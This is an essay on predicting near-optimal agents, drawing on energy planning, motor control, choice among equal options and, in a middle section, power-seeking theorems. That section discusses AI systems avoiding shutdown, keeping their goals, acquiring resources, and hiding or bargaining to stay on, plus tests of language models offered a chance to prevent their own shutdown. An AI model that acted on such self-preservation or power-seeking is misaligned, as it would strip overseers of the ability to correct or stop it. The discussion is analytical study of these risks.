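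Where to build generation and storage is even harder to predict. In a system that cuts emissions by 95%, any one country could do without any one generation or storage technology for less than 5% extra cost, as long as its neighbors made up for it.

As the right-hand column of the table suggests, a predictor can find the best option that lacks a feature and work out how much the agent would have to give up by choosing it. For example, the cheapest plan in which D supplies at least 10 units costs 1,103, which is 9.9% above the minimum. If you are confident that the company won't spend 9.9% more than it needs to, you can predict that D will supply less than 10 units, even if you don't know the company's exact tolerance. This seems more useful than checking whether a feature is shared at a fixed cutoff, since cutoffs are mostly conventions. *Modeling tissue-specific Drosophila metabolism identifies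 high sugar diet-induced metabolic dysregulation in muscle*, on fruit flies, and *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), on imported fuels, both use 10%, but flies and fuel importers may not have that tolerance.

The agent may also have to act before it knows the costs. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) studies investment plans for an industrial site in Germany when future energy and carbon prices are uncertain. A plan's *regret* in a scenario is how much more it costs than the best plan for that scenario. Plans that were optimal for one scenario had regrets of up to 30.9% in another, while the most cautious plan's regret never exceeded 2.2%. The paper then maps all plans whose regret stays within a tolerance in every scenario. At a tolerance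 of 3.5%, the ranges these plans spanned were already about 60% as wide as at 10%.

Those are the right ranges for an agent that hedges against every scenario. If the agent knows the prices but the predictor doesn't, the predictor has to allow for any plan that is near-optimal in at least one scenario, so the ranges can be much wider.

### What one choice reveals about the rest

A predictor who sees part of what the agent does can add it as a constraint and compute the ranges again. Suppose you learn that the company accepts 1% slack and has switched off plant A. You knew almost nothing about B and C before, but now you know that B is running at 59.6 or more and C at no more than just over 40, because leaving A idle uses up nearly all the slack.

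Schricker and colleagues measured this effect in their investment plans. Much of the flexibility in the plans came from surplus equipment, which a company could afford to build but would hardly use. Building it narrowed the remaining choices more than building equipment that the company did use. The plans at the ends of a range can therefore be rather odd. An agent may tolerate a 10% loss without looking for ways to spend it on idle machinery, so its actual choices may well vary less than the ranges allow.

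The software formulas work the same way. In BusyBox, a compact set of Linux tools, choosing to build one self-contained program rules out four other options in the excerpt that Cambelo and colleagues discuss. It rules out two of them indirectly, by excluding a shared library that both need.

### Which errors people correct

People can reach for a cup along many paths, and they never take exactly the same one twice. Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, argue that optimality can predict which aspects of a movement will vary. Muscles are noisy, so the hand keeps drifting off course. Correcting the drift takes effort, and stronger muscle signals are noisier, so a correction can introduce new errors. The best strategy is therefore to correct only the errors that interfere with the task.

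Let v(x) be the expected cost of the rest of the movement if the person acts optimally from state x. A deviation Δx is redundant if v(x + Δx) = v(x). In an approximate derivation for a broad class of systems, Todorov and Jordan find that an optimal controller does not correct redundant deviations and tends to correct others more strongly the more they raise v.

In one of Todorov and Jordan's simulations, two points start 20 cm apart and must stop at the same place, which can be anywhere. They always end up close together, but the meeting place varies a lot from trial to trial. If their midpoint must instead end at zero, it ends in nearly the same place each time, while the distance between the points varies. In another simulation, a point traces an S-shaped curve through several targets. Its path varies least at the targets, and making a target smaller reduces the variation there. Todorov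 and Jordan report that an experiment with people closely matched this last prediction.

Someone who planned a single path and tried to stick to it would correct harmless drift too, so the pattern of variation is evidence about how people control their movements. A predictor who doesn't know where the two points will meet can still predict that the meeting place will vary more than the gap between them, which a range can't express.

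Optimality does much worse at predicting how people divide work among their muscles. De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012), in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, had volunteers move a cursor to 16 targets by pushing with the wrist. In some experiments a computer calculated the cursor's position from the electrical activity of five wrist muscles, so the researchers could change how each muscle affected the cursor. When they removed one muscle's effect entirely, anyone trying to save effort should have stopped using it. The six volunteers instead used it 2.87 times as much, and they still hadn't cut back after 768 trials. When the researchers made a muscle's effect erratic, volunteers went on using it as before, although it threw the cursor off.

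The researchers also temporarily damaged a real muscle in volunteers, who then activated it 1.80 times as much as before. A standard optimal-control model predicted 1.17 times. Scaling up each person's old pattern explained 87% of the variation in how much muscle activity changed, while the optimal-control model explained 6%.

To test whether the volunteers were unable to produce the better patterns, de Rugy and colleagues simulated the mechanics of a wrist turned the other way, for which people already have a suitable pattern. Volunteers still stayed closer to the pattern for their actual posture. An hour and a half to two hours may also be too short for people to find a new optimum, but the researchers reply that it was long enough for volunteers to learn to hit the targets under the new conditions.

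These results don't refute Todorov and Jordan's account of which errors people correct, since the volunteers did adjust their pushes to reach the targets. If people barely mind wasted effort, they may choose by habit among muscle patterns that all reach the target. That explanation fits the results for the cut muscle, but it fits those for the erratic muscle less well, because the erratic muscle made the task itself harder. Either way, a record of someone's past movements is a better guide to which muscles they will use than a calculation of the best way to move.

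### Wrong costs and missing constraints

All these ranges depend on the predictor having the right objective and constraints. Suppose plant A has to pay a pollution charge of 5 per unit and the predictor doesn't know about it. The cheapest plan is then for B to supply 60 units and C to supply 40. A predictor who assumed 0.1% slack would expect A to supply between 50 and 60 units, but A would supply almost nothing.

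Reed and Palsson describe a missing constraint of this kind. *E. coli* has two enzymes that pass electrons to oxygen, and one of them stores more energy per electron. In a model that accounts only for energy, using the other has no advantage. But the two enzymes bind oxygen differently, so which one works better depends on how much oxygen there is.

Researchers don't agree on what the objective for human movement contains. *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination* lists proposals including effort, energy use and comfort, and finds no consensus. De Rugy and colleagues argue that you therefore can't tell whether a movement is optimal just by watching it, so they changed what the muscles did in ways that should have changed the best pattern under any plausible objective.

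Energy models also omit factors such as whether people will accept a wind farm near their homes. Schricker and colleagues cite several studies in which real energy transitions differed substantially from the cheapest ones. A planner can treat such differences as a reason to consider more options, but someone trying to predict the transition has to count them as errors.

A larger tolerance can keep predictions correct despite some of these errors. The predictor who doesn't know about the pollution charge calculates that the plan with B at 60 and C at 40 costs 1,014, which is within 1% of what they think is the minimum. With a 1% tolerance, all of the predictor's ranges are correct, but they are so wide that the predictor can say little except that D will hardly run. A larger tolerance also only works if the predictor's objective is roughly right, so it doesn't help with agents whose goals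 are unknown.

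## Predicting capable agents whose goals are unknown

Suppose you get into a friend's car without knowing where your friend is going. You can't work out which routes are near-optimal, because that depends on the destination. But if the tank is nearly empty, you can predict that your friend will stop for petrol, since driving almost anywhere requires it.

In the earlier predictions about power plants and bacteria, you knew the objective. Every near-optimal policy for it had the predicted feature, because an agent without that feature would have lost more than the tolerance allows. In the car, you don't know the goal, so you rely on a feature that the best policies for *most goals* share. This prediction can fail, because your friend may live around the corner, and then the best policy is to drive past the petrol station.

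You can rule out exceptions if you know the goal. Otherwise, you have to estimate how common they are, which requires a way to count goals or judge how likely each one is.

### Instrumental convergence

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with something else. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that capable agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's current goals, thinking better, and acquiring technology and resources. For example, an AI that only wants to compute digits of pi would have reason to acquire more computers and avoid being switched off, because both would help it compute more digits. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*, and many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous depend on it.

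Examples like this show that some goals favor survival and resources, but not how many do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) treated this as a counting problem.

### Counting goals at a fork

The theorem models an environment as a set of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. A goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number. In the main version, the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the states where it ends up matter.

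Suppose an agent reaches a fork in the road. Going left leads to a single end state, L. Going right leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three end states, R1, R2 and R3. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it enters.

There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0, to the four end states. In six of them L gets the largest reward, so the best policy is to go left. In the other 18, the best policy is to go right.

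The theorem's proof gives a similar conclusion without listing all the assignments. Swapping the rewards of L and R1 turns any goal that sends the agent left into one that sends it right, because the highest reward is now at R1. The swap never turns two different goals into the same one, so at least as many goals send the agent right as left. The argument works when the long-run options on the right contain a copy of those on the left, with different states in the same arrangement.

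"Most" therefore has a precise and rather weak meaning. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements strictly favor the right as strictly favor the left, and ties don't count. Suppose three end states have a reward of 1 and the fourth has 0. One of the four such goals puts the 0 on the left and sends the agent right. The other three make both directions optimal, so the theorem doesn't predict what the agent does under them. "Most" goals still favor the right in the theorem's sense, because one strictly favors the right and none strictly favors the left.

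To get a probability, you need an assumption about how likely each goal is. If the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, exact ties have probability zero and each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three quarters of optimal agents then go right.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward an optimal agent can get from there across many possible goals. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, L has a power of 0.5, and the junction on the right has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. An agent that goes right is seeking power in this sense, which doesn't require anyone else to lose power.

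An agent with a random goal doesn't always do best by seeking power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one road can lead to any of three end states, while another leads more directly to two of them. The first road offers more power (0.75 compared with 0.67) but is better for only a third of goals. The fork avoids this problem because its two sides share no end states.

If being switched off is a single end state and an agent can reach many others by staying on, then staying on is better for most goals. Similarly, a player in the video game Pac-Man may have a ghost on the left and thousands of possible futures in other directions. For most reward functions, the best policy avoids the ghost, even though few of these functions resemble the game's actual score.

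The forecast holds only if the agent looks far enough ahead. An agent that cares only about its next state compares one state on each side of the fork, so with independent rewards it goes left half the time.

### Agents that fall short of the best

Real agents are rarely optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies may not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. An agent is *retargetable* if each goal that sends it left has *n* rearrangements that send it right, and no two left-going goals share a rearrangement. At least *n* times as many goals then send the agent right as left. At the fork, L can swap rewards with any of three end states, so the ratio is at least three to one.

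With independent rewards, an agent that treats the four end states alike goes right three times in four. This is true of an agent that picks at random among all end states within its tolerance, one that ignores its rewards and picks any end state at random, and one that seeks out the worst end state. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on the agent choosing well.

But the agent must be able to reach its goal. Turner and Tadepalli compare driving to a random destination with turning the steering wheel at random. At the fork, a driver who picks a random destination goes right 75% of the time, while one who picks a random direction goes right 50% of the time.

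They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that is hard for learning programs because rewards are rare. DQN, an early deep-learning method, explores too poorly to leave the first room, no matter what the rewards are. Go-Explore, which explores much better, probably learns to leave under many reward functions. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will produce agents with stronger tendencies of this kind.

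The result can fail because of how an agent breaks ties. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent goes left whenever L is within its tolerance of the best end state. It goes left 25% of the time with zero tolerance, 35% at a tolerance of 0.1, 50% at 0.25 and 73% at 0.5. The swap no longer works for such an agent. For example, if L is worth 0.90 and R1 is worth 0.85, an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 goes left both before and after the swap.

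### A theorem that depends on its tie-breaking rule

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines how much information about a designer's preferences an objective must contain for a very capable agent to maximize it safely. Its model breaks ties with the rule described earlier, which numbers the possible outcome distributions and picks the lowest-numbered of those tied for best.

In a simple version of the model, only 1% of outcomes are safe, but 99% of policies lead to safe outcomes, because an agent that acts in ignorance rarely achieves anything. The paper's example is an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there. Only one outcome in a thousand is attainable, and the agent knows which outcomes are attainable but the designer doesn't.

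For the agent to be safe 90% of the time, its objective must then contain at least 5,500 bits of information about what the designer wants. The designer has to supply roughly a thousand recommendations, at about 5.5 bits each, because any single safe outcome will probably be unattainable.

An objective that rates every outcome the same contains no information about the designer's preferences, and all policies tie under it. Under the paper's rule, the agent then brings about the lowest-numbered attainable outcome, which is safe 1% of the time. If the rule numbered policies instead, the agent would carry out policy number one, which is safe 99% of the time. An agent with zero bits of information would then be safer than the theorem's bound allows.

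The proof requires that the agent's choice depend on which outcomes are attainable, not on which policy leads to them. The paper's rule guarantees this even when the objective ranks the outcomes equally. This is a substantial assumption about indifferent agents, because an agent that stays put when it has no reason to move would violate it.

Completely constant objectives are rare, but many objectives are constant over some outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent's reward could be the number of tests its program passes. Many outcomes tie for best under that objective, and they may differ in ways the designer cares about.

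### Which goals to count

The three-quarters figure depends on all four end states having the same reward distribution. If L's reward is instead uniform between 0 and 2, while the others stay between 0 and 1, only 37.5% of agents go right. The theorem still holds, because most agents go right in three of the four ways of assigning the wider range to an end state. But that doesn't help a predictor who knows that L has the wider range.

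Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers try to choose good rewards. But they say designers may still find it hard to specify a goal that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

The forecast also depends on whether goals reward actions or outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If goals assign random rewards to actions, climbing down is best for only a fifth of them. If they assign random rewards to eventual outcomes, climbing down is best for most of them, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli make this distinction and regard retargetability over outcomes as the more worrying case.

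In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that power-seeking theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent. He criticizes, among others, a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent assigns a weight to each region of the universe and takes resources from low-weight regions to improve high-weight ones. Thorstad points out that designers would presumably give a high weight to the region where people live, so the agent would bring resources into it.

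This objection seems right about forecasts for a particular system. A forecaster who knows how the system was trained should use that knowledge instead of counting all goals equally. The objection is weaker against the worry that training may mistakenly give the agent a goal its designers didn't choose. But assessing that worry requires evidence about which goals training tends to produce by mistake, and counting rearrangements doesn't provide it.

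Many goals may also give an agent no reason to prefer the options that power brings. If 90% of the goals an agent might have give it no preference between left and right, and the other 10% favor right three to one, the share of agents going right could be anywhere from 7.5% to 97.5%, depending on how the indifferent agents break ties. Turner and Tadepalli consider this case in Montezuma's Revenge, when every item has the same value, and they expect inductive bias to keep the agent in the first room.

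Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a partial reply. An agent that doesn't care about a region is indifferent to taking its resources, but if those resources are useful elsewhere, the agent strictly prefers a policy that takes something from the region. This argument works for agents that always have a use for more resources, but not for one whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, an example from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Stopping to acquire anything it didn't need would delay the milk.

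### How much of the list survives

Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random, with the value of each possible world drawn independently, and asks which items on Bostrom's list follow. In a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be better. With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being the best, provided the agent can care about which act it performs, so a predictor can be at most 50% confident in any one of them.

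Only three general biases remain. The agent tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that allow more choices later. The first bias can be small. In one illustration, the act that leaves least to chance is best 38% of the time, compared with 33% and 29% for the other two acts. The third bias favors going right at the fork, because that leads to a further choice.

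An agent that keeps more choices open doesn't necessarily survive longer. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. Most of its possible plans start with playing, so an agent with random desires will probably play. The shutdown theorem avoids this case by assuming that staying on gives access to more end states. That assumption needs to be checked for a real shutdown, since an agent might be able to arrange the world in many ways before it is shut down.

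The bias toward keeping one's desires is also disputed. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that leads it to choose *a*. If the values of the three results are independent, keeping its desires is best two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. That may be correct about rationality, but a predictor can still expect an agent that compares results using its present desires to favor keeping them.

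An agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that countries seek power without obliterating every competitor. The theorems can accommodate such agents, since a reward function can give a low value to any state reached by robbery. But we have to use something other than the theorems to estimate how likely an agent is to have such scruples.

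### What tests of AI models can show

Developers can test a language model for these tendencies by giving it a task and an opportunity to prevent its own shutdown. If the model takes the opportunity, that is useful evidence about the model but much weaker evidence about the theorem, which concerns the proportion of goals that favor some behavior. The model is a single case, and its developers didn't pick its goals at random. It may also be imitating stories about machines that resist shutdown, or taking an instruction to finish the task too literally. Testers can investigate these explanations by changing the instructions.

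A closer test would train many agents in the same environment with rearranged rewards, then count how many reach each outcome. In Montezuma's Revenge, researchers could make the key in the first room worth more than a sword elsewhere, then swap the two values. If agents trained on the first rewards fetch the key and agents trained on the second leave for the sword, the training method is retargetable in that setting. The theorem assumes retargetability, so that assumption most needs testing.

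### Direction and destination

With independent rewards, adding end states to the right side of the fork makes an optimal agent's direction easier to predict but its end state harder to predict. If the right side has a thousand end states instead of three, you can be 99.9% sure that the agent will go right, but you have about ten bits of uncertainty about its end state, up from two.

An agent's methods are also uncertain. Turner and colleagues caution that their main theorem covers where agents tend to end up, not which actions they take to get there. You can predict that a friend will stop for petrol without knowing which station they will use. Likewise, an agent that avoids shutdown might hide, bargain or make itself too useful to switch off, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one of these over another.

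*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that you can't always rank options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. For example, one option may offer more money and another more freedom. The paper finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

Timing is hard to predict even in a simple case. Gallow describes an agent that sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. Suppose there are 100 prizes, the agent knows them all in advance, and their values are independent draws from one distribution. You can be 99% sure that the agent will wait on the first day. But the best prize is equally likely to come on any of the 100 days, so any guess about which day the game will end has a 1% chance of being right.

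## Picking among equal options: Buridan's ass and the evidence on people

People face ties all the time. If you buy soup from a shelf of identical cans, you have to take one, although none is better than the others. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how anyone can do this without a reason. Psychologists have recorded which of the cans people choose, and a predictor who knows their results can predict the choice somewhat better than chance.

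### Two dates and two bales of hay

The theologian al-Ghazali (died 1111) imagined a man who longs for two equally appetizing dates and can take only one. He was answering opponents who said that God could have had no reason to create the world at one moment rather than another. Al-Ghazali argued that the man will surely take a date, so the will must have the power to choose without a reason to prefer one option. Champagne (2015), in *Don’t Be an Ass*, quotes him describing this as a power "to differentiate between two similar things".

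The philosopher Averroes, writing later in the 12th century, thought this misdescribed what the man does. In his view, the man prefers taking a date to leaving both, but has no preference about which one.

The puzzle gets its usual name from Jean Buridan, a 14th-century French philosopher. Buridan held that someone who judges two courses of action equally good can only put off deciding until something changes. Later writers mocked this view with a hungry ass that stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves. The ass does not appear in Buridan's known writings. Nicholas Rescher's *Choice Without Preference* (1960) traces the problem's history.

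Leibniz denied that the ass could ever be in this position. He argued in the *Theodicy* (1710) that the options would be perfectly balanced only if the whole universe, including the ass's insides, were the same on the ass's left as on its right. He concluded that something always inclines the ass to one side, even if it is a perception too slight to notice.

Champagne objects that a tiny difference between two options needn't matter to the agent. One can of soup may hold a gram more than another, but that is no reason to take it unless you care about a gram. Champagne also finds it more plausible that people are simply able to pick than that some unnoticed influence, such as sunlight falling on one of two bowls, settles every case.

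Leibniz seems right that two situations are never exactly alike, and Champagne seems right that you can still be indifferent between them. Both can be true because something can cause your pick without being a reason for it. Sunlight on one bowl may draw your hand to it even though you don't care whether your bowl is sunlit. Champagne objects that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing, but it would do so only if it worked by making you prefer the sunlit bowl.

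### Picking and choosing

The distinction between picking and choosing comes from Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's *Picking and Choosing* (1977). You choose when your selection is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the options, as Sunstein quotes them in *Picking vs. Choosing*. You pick when you can't have both options, are indifferent between them, and would rather have either than neither. Sunstein adds that people pick in shops, online and even in the voting booth, and that picking is often easier than choosing.

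On this account, the starving ass makes a mistake about reasons. Its hunger is a reason to eat some hay, which it can do only by eating from a particular bale. It has no reason to prefer one bale to the other, but it doesn't need one, because under standard decision theory it can choose any option that no other option beats. Since eating from either bale is optimal and starving isn't, a predictor can be confident that an optimizing ass will eat, but can't tell which bale it will eat from.

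Following a rule lets you avoid picking only if that rule is better than all the others. If you always take the leftmost can of soup, you have a reason to take that can, and you may have a reason to follow some rule, since it saves thought. But always taking the rightmost can would save just as much thought, so you still had to pick between the rules. Flipping a coin also involves picking, because you have to settle whether heads means left or right. If the leftmost can is nearest the door, though, you have a reason to prefer the leftmost rule and don't have to pick.

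People are much easier to predict, though, if they pick a rule once instead of picking anew each time. Someone who decided ten years ago to always take the leftmost option has been predictable ever since.

*Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) distinguishes four ways of deciding when your reasons don't single out an option: picking, randomizing, deferring and judging. *The Concept of Picking* (Stone, 2011) describes picking as falling back on "a causal process unrelated to reasons", and separates it from a formal lottery such as a coin toss.

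Picking a can and tossing a coin for it are equally arbitrary to you, but quite different for a predictor. A fair coin gives each can a known probability, and no information about you would improve the prediction. If you pick, the cause could be anything, including something a predictor can learn, such as which can catches your eye.

How someone picks can matter ethically too. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients with equal claims to it. If the doctor just picks, a patient's looks or accent might determine the choice, even though the doctor would never accept either as a reason. A lottery rules that out. Shao (2025) argues in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* that leaving a decision to a random device also has a psychological benefit that other arbitrary methods lack.

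### When a small bonus doesn't help

Sometimes you have no preference between two options although they aren't equally good. Suppose you've won a week's holiday, either hiking in the Alps or sightseeing in Rome, and you can't say that either is better. You can test whether you value them equally by adding $20 of spending money to the Rome trip. If the two trips were equal, Rome with $20 would have to be better than the Alps. But many people would be just as undecided as before, in which case the trips weren't equal to begin with. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement test*, and many call options that fail it *incomparable*.

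The test also works on someone's behavior. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, give an example with three options, which could be our trips. A person choosing between the Alps and Rome takes each half the time, even when Rome comes with $20. But between the two Rome trips, the person always takes the one with $20. Nobody who ranks all three trips, allowing ties, and randomizes only among the best could behave like this, because the Alps would have to be equal to both Rome trips when one of those is better than the other.

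Choice frequencies alone are harder to interpret. Someone who takes one option 99% of the time seems more likely to prefer it and sometimes make a mistake, but Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that the person may instead be indifferent and break ties unevenly.

The small-improvement test can also give the wrong result when options are nearly tied. Suppose you do value all the trips on a single scale but can't detect differences worth less than $15, and the Alps are worth $10 more to you than plain Rome. You notice the difference between plain Rome and Rome with $20, but the Alps are only $10 from each, so you can't rank the Alps against either. Any bonus worth more than twice the smallest difference you can detect, in this case more than $30, must break a tie of this kind. So if you still can't decide when Rome comes with $200, overlooking small differences doesn't explain your indecision.

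A predictor facing incomparable options can't compute a near-optimal set in the usual way, because no single score U(a) describes what the agent wants. At best, it can list the options that no other option beats. This list is also harder to narrow than a set of tied options. If you were exactly indifferent between the trips, a predictor could tell that an extra dollar for choosing Rome would send you there, but even $20 might not help it predict your choice if you couldn't compare them.

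### Losing money by flipping coins

Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) proves that flipping a coin between two options you can't compare can cost you money.

Suppose you hold the ticket to Rome with $20. A travel agent offers to swap it for a ticket to the Alps. You can't compare the two, so you flip a coin and accept if it lands heads. If you refuse, the agent asks again, and it takes two offers on average for you to accept. The agent then offers you plain Rome. You can't compare that with the Alps either, so you flip the coin again, and after about two more offers you are going to Rome without the $20. You never accepted something you considered worse than what you held. The agent can then start over, swapping your plain Rome ticket for the Alps and then the Alps for Rome with a $20 fee. Each round costs you $20 and takes four offers on average.

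Danan shows that you can avoid such losses by deliberately choosing one of the options instead of picking at random. For example, you could decide on the Alps and stick to that, or keep whatever ticket you have until someone offers you a better one.

You lose nothing by flipping a coin if you really are indifferent. In that case you prefer Rome with $20 to the Alps, so you refuse the first swap and the travel agent gains nothing.

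Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses similar exploitation to defend a stronger conclusion, that a rational agent can compare any two options. But someone who sticks to the Alps in the example loses nothing, so it is not obvious that they must be able to rank the trips. The disagreement is partly about whether avoiding losses by following a plan is enough, or whether an agent's preferences should protect it without one.

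An agent that protects itself in this way also becomes easier to predict. If you know your friend sticks to earlier selections and already has the Alps ticket, you can predict they will turn down Rome.

### Why the ass might still starve

In Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's account, the ass can take either bale. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that, because of physics, there is no guarantee it will do so before it starves.

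Put one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1, and let the ass start at x, somewhere between them. Write A_t(x) for its position after time t. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so

A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1

Lamport assumes that the ass, like other physical systems, is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in where it starts makes only a small change in where it is at time t. If its position at time t is 0 for a start at one bale and 1 for a start at the other, then starting points in between must produce every position between 0 and 1. So for some starting points, the ass is still between the bales at time t, even if t is the time an ass takes to starve. Lamport's general principle is that no system can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on a continuously varying input.

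Giving the ass a rule, such as "if you can't decide, go left", is often suggested but doesn't solve the problem, because the ass can get stuck deciding whether it can't decide. The proof makes no assumption about how the ass makes up its mind, so it also applies to an ass with a rule, which is still a continuous system.

Another suggestion is that random vibrations will always knock the ass out of its indecision, as they knock over a ball balanced on a knife edge. Lamport replies that vibrations stop you from balancing the ball on purpose, but if it lands near the edge by accident, they are as likely to hold it there as to push it off.

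Quantum mechanics might offer a better escape, since some measurements seem to have only discrete results. Lamport analyzes one such device, which reads a signal from whether a magnet deflects an electron up or down. He finds that the electron could move fast enough to pass between the two detectors. He says he has no general proof that every quantum device would fail in this way.

An ass that always goes left, wherever it starts, never gets stuck, because it doesn't have to make a decision. For many decisions this isn't practical. Lamport's example is a driver at an unguarded railway crossing who has to judge whether there is time to cross. Always waiting would be safe, but drivers won't wait for a train that is an hour away. By continuity, there must be some arrival times at which the driver dithers and ends up on the track. Lamport doesn't know whether this has ever killed anyone, and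 notes that accident investigators wouldn't think to look for it.

Computer engineers know that it happens in circuits. A keyboard or a disk can send a signal at any moment, and the computer has to decide whether to respond after the current instruction or after the next one. Either choice would be fine, but if the signal is changing when the circuit reads it, a wire that should carry 0 or 5 volts may carry 2.5. Some parts of the computer then treat it as a 0 and others as a 1. Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason, before engineers believed it was possible.

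The usual remedy is to wait longer, because the probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. A simple model shows why. Suppose the circuit starts at a distance d from its tipping point, with d equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and drifts away so that its distance after time t is

|d| e^(t/τ)

where τ is a constant that depends on the circuit. The circuit has decided once this distance reaches 1. It is therefore undecided at time t only if |d| is less than e^(−t/τ), which has probability e^(−t/τ). Waiting for 10τ leaves about one case in 22,000 undecided, and waiting for 20τ leaves one in 485 million.

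In the same model, a circuit that is still undecided after 10τ must have started within 1/22,000 of its tipping point. A predictor would have to measure the starting point at least that precisely to know which way the circuit will go. Lamport mentions two psychological models in which people's decision times also grow without limit as the evidence gets closer to balanced. If those models are roughly right, a long hesitation is a sign that the options are nearly tied for that person and that a forecast of their choice deserves less confidence.

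### Which can do people take?

People who pick a can of soup rarely hesitate for long, and their picks aren't evenly spread. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Almost four times as many people chose the rightmost pair as the leftmost. In a fuller report the next year, Wilson and Nisbett gave the shares from left to right as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%.

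Position influenced which pair of stockings the shoppers took, but nobody mentioned it when the experimenters asked for reasons. The shoppers talked about the stockings instead, and when the experimenters suggested position, nearly all of them denied that it could have played a part. So asking people how they break ties may not reveal how they do it.

Other studies have found that people prefer the middle. Christenfeld (1995), in *Choices from Identical Options*, recorded which items people took from supermarket shelves, which public toilet stalls they used and which boxes they marked on a questionnaire. In each case people avoided the ends. The British Psychological Society describes later experiments that offered five options at a time, including one with identical white socks pinned to a board. Rodway, Schepman and Thoma (2016), in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*,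 discuss an experiment that showed people nine products arranged in a square on a screen. People took the central product 60% more often than similar products elsewhere.

| What people picked | Favored position | Share of picks | Share if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four pairs of stockings | Rightmost | 40% | 25% |
| A product from one of four rows | Middle two rows | 71% | 50% |
| One of four toilet stalls | Middle two stalls | 60% | 50% |
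| One of nine products on a screen | Center | About 17% | 11% |
| One of five items | Center | About 23% | 20% |

These patterns help a predictor, but only slightly. With four equally likely options, the predictor starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the shares lowers this to about 1.85 bits for the stockings and about 1.87 bits for the supermarket rows, if the two middle rows were equally popular and so were the two end rows.

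A predictor also has to know what kind of choice a person is making. When Christenfeld gave people routes of equal length with equally many turns, in mazes, on maps and around a campus, the pattern reversed, and people avoided the middle routes and tended to take the first or the last, most often the last. Christenfeld considers whether both patterns save mental effort. That makes sense for the last route, since someone who walks straight until they have to turn never has to decide which corner to turn at.

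*Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays* (Bar-Hillel, 2015) reviews many such results, which seem to contradict each other. People tend to choose items in the middle of supermarket shelves and multiple-choice tests, but items at the start or end of restaurant menus. On ballots, the first position has the largest advantage. In *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?* (2019), Bar-Hillel recalls expecting people to prefer the middle of menus. A student's data from a laboratory and a restaurant showed the opposite for drinks, main dishes and desserts, and Bar-Hillel took more than ten years to work out why.

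Her explanation is that people see a whole shelf at once but read a menu one line at a time. On a shelf, the middle gets more attention and is often easier to reach. Using the same framework, the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice* adds that items at the edge may seem less representative. In a list, people tend to favor what they read first or last.

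People who guess on multiple-choice tests favor the middle answers, even though they read the answers in order. Bar-Hillel treats a test as a game of hide-and-seek. Question writers tend to hide the correct answer in the middle, and guessers tend to look for it there. Only placing the answer at random would keep guessers from exploiting its position.

When people want others to predict them, their choices among equally good options can become very easy to predict. Bar-Hillel describes an experiment by the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked students to imagine having to meet someone in Manhattan without having agreed on a time or place. Almost all of them chose noon, and most chose the information booth at Grand Central station. Any other spot would have worked as well if both people had gone there, so each student looked for the one the other person would think of.

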